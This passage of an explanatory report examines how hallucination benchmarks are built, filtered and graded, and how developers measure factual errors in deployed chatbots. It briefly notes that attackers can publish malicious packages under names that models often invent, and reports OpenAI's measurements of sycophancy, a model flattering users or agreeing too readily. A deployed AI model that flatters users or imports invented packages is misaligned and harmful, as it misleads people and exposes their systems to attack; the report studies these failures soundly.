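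Some of the filters also removed conversations where errors were likely. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the log, reports that most of the questions in a sample of 100,000 English conversations concerned coding and software. AuthenHallu leaves out the clusters about writing code. Filtering out conversations with blanked-out names probably also removed many questions about individuals, the subject on which most models in WildHallucinations did worst.

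### Facts on which web pages disagree

Even a well-documented fact can be hard to grade, because web pages contradict each other. WildHallucinations examined 119 claims that its checker had rejected in responses from two models with web search, and attributed 18% of the rejections to contradictory information on the web. For example, one page called a Microsoft researcher an assistant managing director, and another called her a deputy managing director. Most benchmark builders treat such cases as a nuisance, but ElephantBench, the benchmark in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, consists entirely of them.

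When developers assemble training data, they often use an automatic filter to score web pages for quality and discard those with low scores. ElephantBench uses the discarded pages as its source, on the theory that they contain facts that rarely appear in training data.

To find disagreements without comparing every page with every other, the researchers had a model label each page by subject, then paired pages that shared a label or mentioned the same person, place or event. Grouping by subject alone ruled out at least 93% of the possible pairs. The model then read both pages in each remaining pair and decided whether they agreed about a fact, contradicted each other or discussed different things.

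The builders sampled 4,127 of the contradictions and had GPT-5.6 Sol write two questions about each, one naming the subject and the other describing it through clues, for a total of 8,254 questions. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27, so a complete answer mentions both.

The builders then checked the questions in three stages. A model confirmed that the original pages contained both answers, an agent searched the web for independent, authoritative sources supporting each answer, and people reviewed the results. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,094 questions, about 13% of those written.

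They put the questions to 32 models without access to the web. Kimi K3 did best. It gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, only one to 45.3%, and neither answer or a wrong one to 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both answers to 44.2%, and Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, to 1.7%. On average, the models gave both answers to 38.7% of the questions about people, organizations and events, but to only 6.2% of those about consumer products and services. For example, no model gave both reported prices, $4 and $7, for a cheap phone called the Freedom 251.

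ElephantBench mainly measures omissions, because a partial answer usually isn't a hallucination. Sources disagree about Mother Teresa's birth date because she was baptized on August 27, so a model that answers only August 26 is right but gets only partial credit. For full credit on a question about the prison sentences that an Italian court gave the designers Dolce and Gabbana, a model has to mention both the jail time reported by one source and the suspended sentence reported by another. Only the failures can contain hallucinations, and they also include answers in which the model said it didn't know.

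The 1,094 questions also cover only 402 separate disagreements, so they are not all independent. For a score near 50%, 1,094 independent questions would give a margin of error of about 3 points, while 402 would give nearly 5. The top three models scored within about two points of one another, so their order means little.

The builders' checks also make the questions less obscure. An answer that appears only on an obscure, discarded page fails the second stage, because both answers need support from an authoritative source such as Wikipedia. For each of the 1,094 questions, at least one model gave at least one accepted answer, as one would expect if the checks had removed the facts that hardly anyone had written about. The remaining questions often concern a little-known version of a well-known fact, such as Frederick Douglass's birth year, rather than a little-known subject.

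### Whose chats are public

Chat logs are also a selective sample, even before benchmark builders filter them. Companies with hundreds of millions of users seldom release their chat logs, so researchers depend on conversations from people who used a research website or agreed to make their chats public.

The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a website where anyone could try and compare models for free. Zheng and colleagues write that most of the site's users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Some clusters of questions contained many near-identical messages, which may have come from automated scripts. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations collected. People who wanted help with a confidential contract had good reason to use another service.

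The chat logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each have their own oddities. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both, showed that WildChat has a distinct group of conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and that LMSYS-Chat-1M has a group about chemistry.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares WildChat with a private dataset of 2024 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The table shows, for each service, the share of conversations on four subjects among people who used it on ten days or fewer.

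| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The difference in what people wanted matters even more for hallucination. By the end of the period studied, simple factual lookups made up 49% of Copilot conversations and 17% of those in WildChat. A benchmark that copied WildChat's mix of requests would therefore contain about a third as many factual lookups as one that copied Copilot's. Copilot is part of a search engine, so its users may look up more facts than users of other chatbots, and neither figure describes chatbots in general.

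Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents highly active users, and warn that benchmarks derived from it may not generalize to the average user. They also find that much of its later traffic consisted of identical templates, as if software had sent it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots for fiction, agrees that WildChat isn't representative but calls it probably the best public dataset available.

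WildChat gives a time and a hashed IP address for each conversation, so researchers can roughly group conversations by user. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in both logs, notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M gives neither. *AuthenHallu* therefore couldn't correct its margin of error for users who appear more than once, because ten similar conversations could have come from ten people or from one.

### Why builders filter, and what it costs

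The four benchmarks begin with different material, and their scores answer different questions.

| Benchmark | Source | What the builders filtered out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations | Names in a million WildChat conversations | Non-English and toxic messages, ambiguous names, names with no usable web page | Accuracy of short descriptions of names that the open web documents |
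| HaluEval-Wild | About 100,000 ShareGPT conversations | Queries unlike those that drew apologies, queries that Alpaca handled, "Other Types" | Hallucination rate on hard queries, with five types of request weighted equally |
| AuthenHallu | A million LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations | Other languages, unsafe content, conversations without exactly two exchanges, stories, code, conversations far from a cluster's centre | Hallucination rate of 2023 models in typical short English conversations |
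| ElephantBench | Web pages that a quality filter rejected | Facts on which the pages agree, answers without independent authoritative support | How often a model recalls both published versions of a fact |

None of these scores estimates prevalence.

Benchmark builders have good reason to filter out items without a checkable answer, since these add noise to the score and can bias it badly. Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of 1,000 answers, and the grader judges 900 of them perfectly but cannot check the other 100 and guesses at random, with even odds. It will report about 45 hallucinations among the 900 and 50 among the 100, for a rate of 9.5%, nearly twice the true one. Dropping the 100 uncheckable answers brings the measured rate back to about 5%, provided that the model hallucinates no more often on them than on the rest.

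Graders have difficulty even with items that benchmark builders considered checkable. When AuthenHallu's three annotators independently judged 200 conversations, their agreement was 0.591 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A single annotator labeled the other 200. Trivia+'s 18 trained annotators could consult the source documents, but were individually right only about 77% of the time.

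HaluEval-Wild used GPT-4 to write the reference answers, with the help of web search, and to grade the models against them. In a check on 20 queries, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 17 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and 14 of GPT-4-Turbo's. Of the seven GPT-4-Turbo answers that GPT-4 or the experts marked as hallucinated, both marked only one. Twenty queries are too few to measure the grader's accuracy, but the result casts doubt on small differences between good models' scores.

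ElephantBench applied the strictest checks to its answers, and its grading was the most consistent. Its automatic grader agreed with human annotators on 90–93% of responses from four leading models, or 0.82–0.88 on a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement. The comparison with AuthenHallu isn't exact, since ElephantBench's graders only had to match each response to a list of accepted answers, which the filtering was meant to make possible.

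Chen and colleagues have proposed seven properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have:

- errors that models made without instructions to do so
- test labels that people have verified
- tasks with long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes in them
- errors that contradict the source as well as errors that it neither supports nor contradicts
- answers from several models
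- material from several fields

The Trivia+ paper examined 23 earlier benchmarks and found none that had all seven properties on its list. HaluEval-Wild had two. Trivia+ has all seven, though the paper describes the list as a practical framework and not a complete one.

Following the list would improve most benchmarks, but the list has little to do with coverage. A benchmark could have all seven properties and still contain only common questions. None of the properties requires builders to match how often requests occur in real use or to report what they removed. The first property is also weaker than it sounds, because it accepts any error a model makes unprompted, even on questions from an old quiz dataset that no user ever asked.

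A record of removals would at least show how much a score leaves open. Suppose the builders remove a share r of their source material and measure a hallucination rate h on the rest. The rate for all of the material must then lie between

(1 − r) · h and (1 − r) · h + r,

depending on whether the removed part contains no hallucinations or nothing else. If they remove 20% and measure 10%, the overall rate is somewhere between 8% and 28%. AuthenHallu's builders removed about 97% of their million conversations before they chose the final 400. Even if 31.4% were exactly right for the 25,600 that remained, the rate for the whole log could be anything from about 1% to 98%.

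The true figure is probably not near either end, and most of the removed conversations could have been checked. The builders dropped many because they were in another language or had the wrong number of turns. This made the work manageable but was unrelated to whether an answer could be graded. Experts could narrow the range by grading a small random sample of the removed conversations. The same would work for some of the names that WildHallucinations dropped, such as those with several meanings, if the grader had the original message for context. A grader might have to phone the bakery that has only a Facebook page to check claims about it.

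## Test items drawn from law, medicine, code and other specialist fields

Many benchmark builders take their items from specialist fields, partly because official records make a court case, a medical guideline or a software package much easier to check than a claim about an obscure bakery. These fields also have a great deal of rare material in one place. PubMed, an index of medical research, gives every article a number, and Cossio describes a benchmark called Med-HALT that includes a test where the model has to name the article from its number. Hardly any user would ask this, but a builder can write thousands of such questions and check every answer exactly.

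Errors in these fields can also cost more. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports that one US court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 over filings that cited invented cases.

### Looking up a package name

Most programs *import* packages, which are collections of code that other people have written. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the public registry of packages for the programming language Python. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, use it to test whether models invent packages:

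1. They take a question from the programming forum Stack Overflow, such as how to stack columns into rows, and ask the model for a program that solves it.
2. A script lists every package that the program imports.
3. The script looks up each name in PyPI.
4. The share of names missing from PyPI is the score for that response. If a program imports four packages and one is missing, the score is 25%.
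5. The average over all responses is the model's hallucination rate.

Checking package names against the registry requires no judgment, so it takes little effort and gives the same result every time. But a name can be missing from the registry without being invented. One of the "hallucinated" packages in programs by Llama-2-7B was rest_framework, which many working programs import and the registry lists as djangorestframework. Others, such as your_module, look like placeholders for the user to replace.

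A registry lookup can also accept a package name that it should reject. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, warn that an attacker who notices a package name that models often invent can publish a malicious package under it. The lookup then counts that name as correct.

A program can also call a function that doesn't exist in a real package. For example, the data-handling package pandas has no function called read_jsonl, but checking package names alone wouldn't catch a call to it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) therefore also check function calls and installation commands in *HalluHard*. Because a program can define its own functions, they give the whole response to a language model with web search instead of looking up each call separately. This catches more kinds of error, but the verdict again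 depends on a model's judgment.

### Nine tasks with nine checkers

HALoGEN has 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, one of which covers package names. Ravichander and colleagues gave the prompts to 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the results for GPT-4, one of the two best models. In the last three tasks, the model should decline because the request is based on something false.

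| Task | Checked with | Prompts answered (%) | Hallucination rate in answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing packages | PyPI | 100 | 4 |
| Summarizing news | Language model | 100 | 3 |
| Simplifying text | Language model | 100 | 5 |
| Writing biographies | FActScore | 95 | 13 |
| Yes/no puzzles | Program | 100 | 86 |
| Counting and listing | Program | 100 | 63 |
| Finding references for false claims | Semantic Scholar, an index of research | 48 | 33 |
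| Describing meetings that never happened | Language model | 0 | – |
| Listing more items than exist | Program | 39 | 65 |

The paper's best-known figure, that models hallucinate up to 86% of the time, comes from the yes/no puzzles. In these, a model must say whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with a certain background exists, or whether a series of flights connects two cities. The right answer is "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to all the others. A model that tends to give one answer can therefore do very well or very badly regardless of how well it can solve the puzzles. RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model, had a hallucination rate of only 39%. Fan and colleagues don't count reasoning mistakes as hallucinations, so their definition would exclude this task.

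The lowest rates are also uncertain, because the language model that checked the summaries agreed with human judgment on 91 of 100 claims. GPT-4's rate was 3% and GPT-3.5's was 2%, a difference far smaller than the checker's error rate. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) used only HALoGEN's programmatically checked tasks, so that its results wouldn't depend on a model's judgment.

Ravichander and colleagues also searched large collections of training text for the origin of the errors. They distinguish three cases: the correct fact was in the text (type A), the error was in the text or the model took something out of context (type B), or neither was there (type C). The origin varied by task. Between 38% and 72% of the invented package names appeared in the text, often as the name of a file in somebody's own project. When models gave a senator the wrong university, the right one was usually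 in the text. The names of two people who never met seldom appeared in the same document, so the models had little basis in the text for a story about their meeting.

This is fairly weak evidence about causes. Only one of the models, OLMo, had published its training text, and for the others the researchers searched collections that the developers might have used. The 72% is 21 of 29 names. A model could also have made up a name like my_class without copying it from anywhere. Still, the differences between tasks are large enough to suggest that fixing one kind of error may do little for another. More reliable recall would help with the senators, but not with a file name that the model mistakes for a public package.

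### Real sources with invented contents

HalluHard tests both whether cited sources are real and whether the claims citing them are true. Its 950 opening questions cover law (250), medicine (250), research (250) and code (200). Most of the law questions come from an earlier study of legal AI tools, and the rest resemble past California bar exam questions. The medical questions come from published guidelines, and the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of those papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30, so the set deliberately includes rarely cited work.

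After each of the model's first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question as the user. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources. For subjects other than code, software then picks five claims from each answer, finds the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. For example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA for the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

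The table gives the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. The figures for code are shares of responses, and the others are shares of claims.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Law | Research | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
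| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate across the four fields, 30.2%, followed by GPT-5.2-thinking with search at 38.2%. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* rounds both to about 30%. The models date from late 2025, so these rates don't show how the newest models perform.

Whether search solves the problem depends a lot on the test. On SimpleQA's short questions, GPT-5-thinking with search gets 95.1% right, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the questions are flawed. Fan and colleagues argue that such results don't carry over to long answers with citations. In their own data, search lowered six of the eight rates, several by a lot. It raised the other two by 2.1 and 3.3 points, but chance could produce increases that small with at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses.

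Search mainly reduces invented sources. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5. But even with search, the cited source still didn't support 52% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 30% of Opus 4.5's. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers and Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia pages, which probably explains part of the gap.

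HalluHard's hallucination rates can include true statements. The legal judge is told to reject a citation if a single detail is wrong, such as the year or the page, and to reject a description that the source supports only in part. A correct statement of the law with a wrong page number therefore counts as a hallucination. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research questions, it agreed with human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of contents. If all the disagreements about contents went in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate as low as 18% or as high as 42%.

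The follow-up questions make it possible to measure how hallucination rates change during a conversation, which single questions can't do. In law, research and medicine, models hallucinated more in later answers, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers to research questions appeared again later. In code, the rate fell because the follow-ups tended to narrow the task from building a whole program to fixing one function.

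In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models often declined to answer about the invented ones but guessed about the real ones. The researchers suspect that a model has seen enough traces of a real but obscure work to prompt a guess. Benchmark builders like invented items because any specific answer must be wrong. But if this pattern is general, tests with invented items overstate how well models abstain on questions about rare facts. GPT-4's perfect record on HALoGEN's impossible meetings may be an example.

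### Six thousand short questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The researchers chose these six domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

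GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded them. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The builders also tested each question on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard. Accuracy on the set therefore shows how models compare on difficult facts, not how often they are right about law or health in general.

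The models have no access to search, and the instructions tell them that it is better to admit ignorance than to answer wrongly. The main score is

net score = 100 · (correct − wrong) / all questions,

so an abstention counts as zero, and so does a partly correct answer. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

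Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and no model answered more than 39% of the questions correctly. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with a net score of 43 and 65% of questions answered correctly. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a net score of 67 and 79% correct, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The real improvement is therefore larger than the difference between these scores.

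Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", but with an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21% of all questions correctly, and its figures imply that it got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, although it has the highest net score. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. Voss describes this as hallucinating on about 4% of factual questions, but the share of all questions the model got wrong must be lower, unless it got none right. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, comes third with 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

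Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and 12% wrong. Suppose another model gets 55% right and 2% wrong, and abstains on the rest. If a wrong answer loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the hypothetical model scores 53. If a wrong answer loses nine points, as it would at a confidence threshold of 90%, the scores are −29 and 37. A hospital could reasonably prefer the hypothetical model, while the developer of a quiz app could reasonably prefer Fable 5.2.

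Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them. When it launched the new version in October 2026, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so there was no sign that training on the public questions had inflated the results. But this correlation can't show whether either set covers what people ask.

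### When the question is at fault

A test can also report a hallucination that the model didn't commit. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave six models coding problems from three benchmarks whose solutions must use existing packages, or *libraries*. They ran the resulting programs and counted certain error messages as signs of invented library features, such as a function that doesn't exist. These errors occurred in 8.1% to 40% of responses, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models were fairly old or small, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen3 8B.

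They then read 600 of these failures, 200 from each benchmark, to determine the cause, and found that many had little to do with the model.

| Share of inspected failures (%) | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question unclear about input or output | 1.1 | 36.9 | 34.1 |
| Error in the test code | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Test accepts only some valid solutions | 15.8 | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Total | 19.7 | 44.9 | 52.2 |

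Some questions in BigCodeBench mention a "dataset" without saying what form it takes. If a model writes a program for a table with named columns but the test supplies a plain grid of numbers, the program crashes with the same error message that an invented function would cause. Other tests look up a chart's title in only one of the ways the library allows.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues link the unclear questions to length. DS-1000's questions average 872 characters and ODEX's average 88. But BigCodeBench's questions average 663 characters and are at fault about as often as ODEX's, so length can't be the main explanation.

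If a model's measured hallucination rate on BigCodeBench is 20% and unclear questions cause 34.1% of its failures, excluding those failures lowers the rate to about 13%. Also excluding failures caused by faulty or narrow tests lowers it to a little under 10%. This assumes that the 200 failures are typical of the rest. It is reasonable to include some unclear requests, since real users write them too, but it is a mistake to accept only one reading of them and call the others hallucinations.

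When the researchers removed the flawed questions and repeated their analysis, however, the measured rate moved by less than a percentage point on average, and the order of the models stayed almost the same. One likely reason is that they had checked only the 600 failures for flaws. They removed between 3% and 7.7% of each benchmark's questions, and many flawed ones probably remained among those they hadn't checked. A flawed question also tends to make every model fail, which raises all the error rates without affecting the order. A benchmark with many flawed questions can therefore still be useful for choosing between two models, even if its error rates are far too high.

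### Does a good rank carry over?

If a model's rank in one field, such as law, predicted its rank in others, such as medicine, a few fields could stand in for the rest. HalluHard makes it possible to check this because it tested 17 model configurations in all four of its fields. The rank correlation between pairs of these fields, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones, ranges from 0.79 for medicine and code to 0.98 for medicine and research.

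Much of the agreement in these figures comes from the large gap between strong and weak models, so they are weaker evidence for transfer than they appear. GPT-5-nano, for example, is last or nearly last in every field. Among the six configurations with the lowest average rates, the correlation between law and code drops from 0.89 to 0.37, and between medicine and code from 0.79 to 0.20. Opus 4.5 with search is first in law, research and medicine but third in code, behind Opus 4.5 without search. Six configurations is a very small sample, and some of the differences between them are within the margin of error. But most people are choosing among the best models, and for those, rank in another field is a poor guide to rank in code.

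Ravichander and colleagues conclude from HALoGEN that no single domain predicts the others well. The models rank in much the same order on summarizing and simplifying, as expected, since both tasks rework a supplied text. But their scores for packages and biographies have a rank correlation of about zero. This is partly an artifact, because all 14 models score between 0.91 and 0.96 for packages, so small differences decide the order, and Alpaca 7B shares first place only because it seldom writes a useful program and so has few chances to make errors.

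In the first results of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Jackson and colleagues take this as a reason to choose models by field. But these three models were also the top three overall, and less than five points apart. With about 1,000 questions per domain, the margin of error on a net score is around five points, so some of the differences in which model leads may be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the results of Grok 4 Fast, which ranked 16th overall but seventh in science.

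Error rates carry over from one field to another much less well than ranks do. Without search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 45% of its legal claims and 86% of its medical ones. Someone who knew only the legal figure could guess that Opus 4.5 would be among the better models in medicine, but would greatly underestimate how often it errs there.

### What the fields leave out

Many questions belong to several fields at once, and adding more fields to a benchmark does not necessarily cover them. A nurse may want to know whether she is allowed to change a dose for a patient with kidney disease, which is a question of both medicine and law. A model could know the right dose and the relevant law and still combine them wrongly. Each question in AA-Omniscience belongs to one of 42 topics, which form 861 possible pairs. Some medical benchmarks come closer to how people work within their field, but they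 still test medicine alone. Lu, Liu and colleagues, for instance, use conversations of several turns and clinical case reports.

Rules also differ from place to place. HalluHard's legal questions are about American law, and one of its main examples of a medical source is NICE, which issues guidelines for England. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that many of their sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries. A model that does well on these could still give a tenant in Portugal the wrong notice period. Rules change over time, too. HalluHard uses guidelines from before 2023 because models are likely to have seen them in training, so it doesn't test whether a model knows that a guideline has since been replaced.

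All of AA-Omniscience's questions are in English, and Artificial Analysis measures multilingual performance separately, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Researchers have begun to fill such gaps one language at a time. K-FinHallu covers Korean financial conversations, and *PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) covers Persian. *PerHalluEval* found that models trained specifically for Persian hallucinated about as much as others, so a developer can't assume that a model trained for a particular language doesn't need to be tested in it.

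Programming languages show the same pattern. In HalluHard, GPT-5 hallucinated in 29% of its responses about Python and 62% of those about Elixir, a much less common language. Opus 4.5's rates were closer, at 20% and 23%, so stronger models may be less affected. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested only Python, because they found no suitable benchmarks for other languages.

Benchmark builders also choose fields partly because the answers are easy to check, which leaves out fields where they are not. Law has case reports and medicine has guidelines, but there is no registry for how to calm a frightened horse or repair an old window frame. People ask chatbots about these things too, and specialist benchmarks still won't cover them no matter how many fields their builders add.

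### The case for covering only one field

A developer may not need test items from all these fields. If a company uses a model only to write Python programs with 40 approved packages, the model's performance on Portuguese tenancy law doesn't matter. In the formula for prevalence, p(x) is then zero for nearly every kind of request, and the test only has to represent the few that remain. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend testing a model in the domain where it will be used.

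A narrow use can make some errors impossible. The company can block every program that imports a package outside its list of 40, so no invented package will reach a user. It doesn't need to know how often the model invents packages. A general chatbot can't be protected this way against errors about facts in the world.

The remaining errors are harder to deal with. For example, a program can import an approved package and misuse it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected library hallucinations and judged that tools that check code without running it could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of them, depending on the benchmark. Test items also have to match the work the model will be used for. An Elixir team can learn little from results for "code" if most of the items are in Python, and a test based on medical guidelines may not resemble the questions that nurses at a particular hospital ask. Users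 also sometimes ask about other fields. Someone may ask the company's coding assistant whether a package's license allows commercial use, and a wrong answer could do more harm than a crash.

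## Observation of systems in use

The most direct way for developers to learn how a system errs is to examine its answers to users. They can check the answers in a random sample of traffic and, before releasing a new model, have it write the next answer in old conversations. Outsiders can rarely do either, so they mostly collect errors that somebody noticed and reported, such as invented cases in court filings.

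### ChatGPT on ordinary requests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of the company's models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for major and minor errors. With browsing on, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of the older o3's.

OpenAI published these results the day it released gpt-5-thinking, so the model probably wrote its answers during testing rather than in conversations with users. The test samples what people ask, but its results apply to actual use only if the model behaves the same way in the finished product.

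OpenAI also ran both models on SimpleQA's short, hard questions and on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, which ask for long factual answers.

| Test | Browsing | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | o3's rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts, incorrect claims | On | 12.7% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| ChatGPT prompts, responses with a major error | On | 22.0% | 4.8% | 4.6 |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | Off | 46% | 40% | 1.15 |
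| LongFact and FActScore, incorrect claims | On and off | – | – | Over 5 |

The error rate for gpt-5-thinking is about nine times as high on SimpleQA as on claims in ChatGPT answers. Browsing accounts for much of the difference. Fan and colleagues noted that the same model answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly with search, so its error rate is then at most 4.9%. The denominators also differ, because a SimpleQA answer consists of one obscure fact, while a typical ChatGPT answer contains several claims, many of them easy.

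The last column matters more to someone choosing between models. On claims in ordinary ChatGPT answers, gpt-5-thinking showed a nearly threefold improvement over o3. A developer who looked only at SimpleQA would expect almost no gain in accuracy, and one who looked only at LongFact and FActScore would expect more than a fivefold improvement. All of these figures can be right because they average over different requests.

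The traffic figures depend on the grader's judgments. People independently judged claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors the people had missed.

The 75% agreement between the grader and people is hard to reconcile with the low error rates. If the checked claims had been a random sample from answers like o3's, the grader would have marked only about 13% of them wrong. Disagreement on 25% would then mean that the grader accepted, and people rejected, at least 12% of the claims. That would be surprising, because the grader finds more errors than people do. The checked claims probably included far more doubtful ones than ordinary answers do, in which case the 75% can't be used to correct the 4.5% error rate.

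The comparison between the two models is more reliable, since the same grader judged both. If it wrongly flagged 2% of correct claims and caught every real error, the true rates would be about 2.6% for gpt-5-thinking and 10.9% for o3, a reduction of 77% instead of the reported 65%. Such false alarms make the newer model's improvement look smaller than it is.

OpenAI did measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in answers that users received. On a prepared test, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o. In early trials with users, sycophancy in a random sample of responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The same comparison for hallucinations would show whether the 4.5% figure holds in actual use.

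### Conversations chosen because they are hard

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with versions of GPT-5.6 called Sol and Luna. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) compares their factual error rates with GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of prompts. The first represents conversations that depend heavily on facts, the second consists of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the third set and roughly 30% lower on the other two.

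OpenAI warns that none of these error rates reflects how common hallucinations are in production. The set of fact-heavy conversations comes closest, because it is meant to represent one part of the traffic. Calculating a rate for all traffic would also require knowing how large that part is and how often the model errs on everything else.

User-flagged conversations can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. If two equally good models each err on 10% of requests, independently of each other, then on a set made up of the first model's errors, the first would fail every time and the second only about 10% of the time. Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias is smaller in practice. It also doesn't seem to explain the results for GPT-5.6, because Sol improved by about as much on the other two sets, and Luna improved less on the flagged conversations than on the medical, legal and financial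 ones.

Flagged errors are still a good way to check whether a new model repeats mistakes that bothered users of the old one, but they can't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Questions written to resemble users' questions

A developer with little traffic may ask a language model to write questions like those of real users. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares such synthetic questions with real ones put to the Danish National Encyclopedia's chatbot, which answers from about 240,000 articles. The study concerns retrieval, not hallucination. The chatbot declines to answer when its search finds no relevant article, so the quality of the service depends mainly on how often the search finds one.

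Hussain and Nielbo took 1,000 queries from the encyclopedia's logs and had GPT-5.2 write 1,000 questions based on its articles. They had another model rewrite the generated questions as short keyword phrases and as natural questions, then ran all four sets through five search methods. Of the methods that worked well, Hybrid used the least computation. It combines keyword search with search by meaning. HyDE, which uses more computation, has a language model write an imaginary answer and searches for articles that resemble it.

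On real queries, Hybrid found something 72.2% of the time and HyDE 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 percentage points. On the synthetic keyword phrases, the gain was 32.9 points, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated the benefit of HyDE, the more expensive method, more than twofold.

The paper's headline contrast is larger. Based on synthetic questions, over 90% of queries appeared to need a language model's help, but only 27.8% of real queries did. The two figures seem to use different criteria. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which Hybrid found nothing. Methods that used a language model found something for 93–95% of synthetic questions, so with a gain of 32.9 points, Hybrid must have failed on about 39% of the keyword phrases. The comparable figures are therefore about 39% for synthetic queries and 27.8% for real ones.

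The synthetic questions also made the encyclopedia look more complete than it was. Even HyDE found nothing for 13.6% of real queries, about twice the failure rate of the best methods on synthetic ones. A chatbot that answered such queries anyway would have to rely on its memory, so a synthetic test would understate how often it risked hallucinating.

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the mismatch to the form of the questions. Real users typed a few words, such as *Menneskets anatomi* ("human anatomy"), while synthetic questions were longer and had a richer vocabulary. But the gap was large even for questions shortened to keywords. Another likely reason is that GPT-5.2 wrote the synthetic questions from articles, so the encyclopedia covered the subject of every one, whereas real users don't know what it covers.

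### Replaying old conversations with a new model

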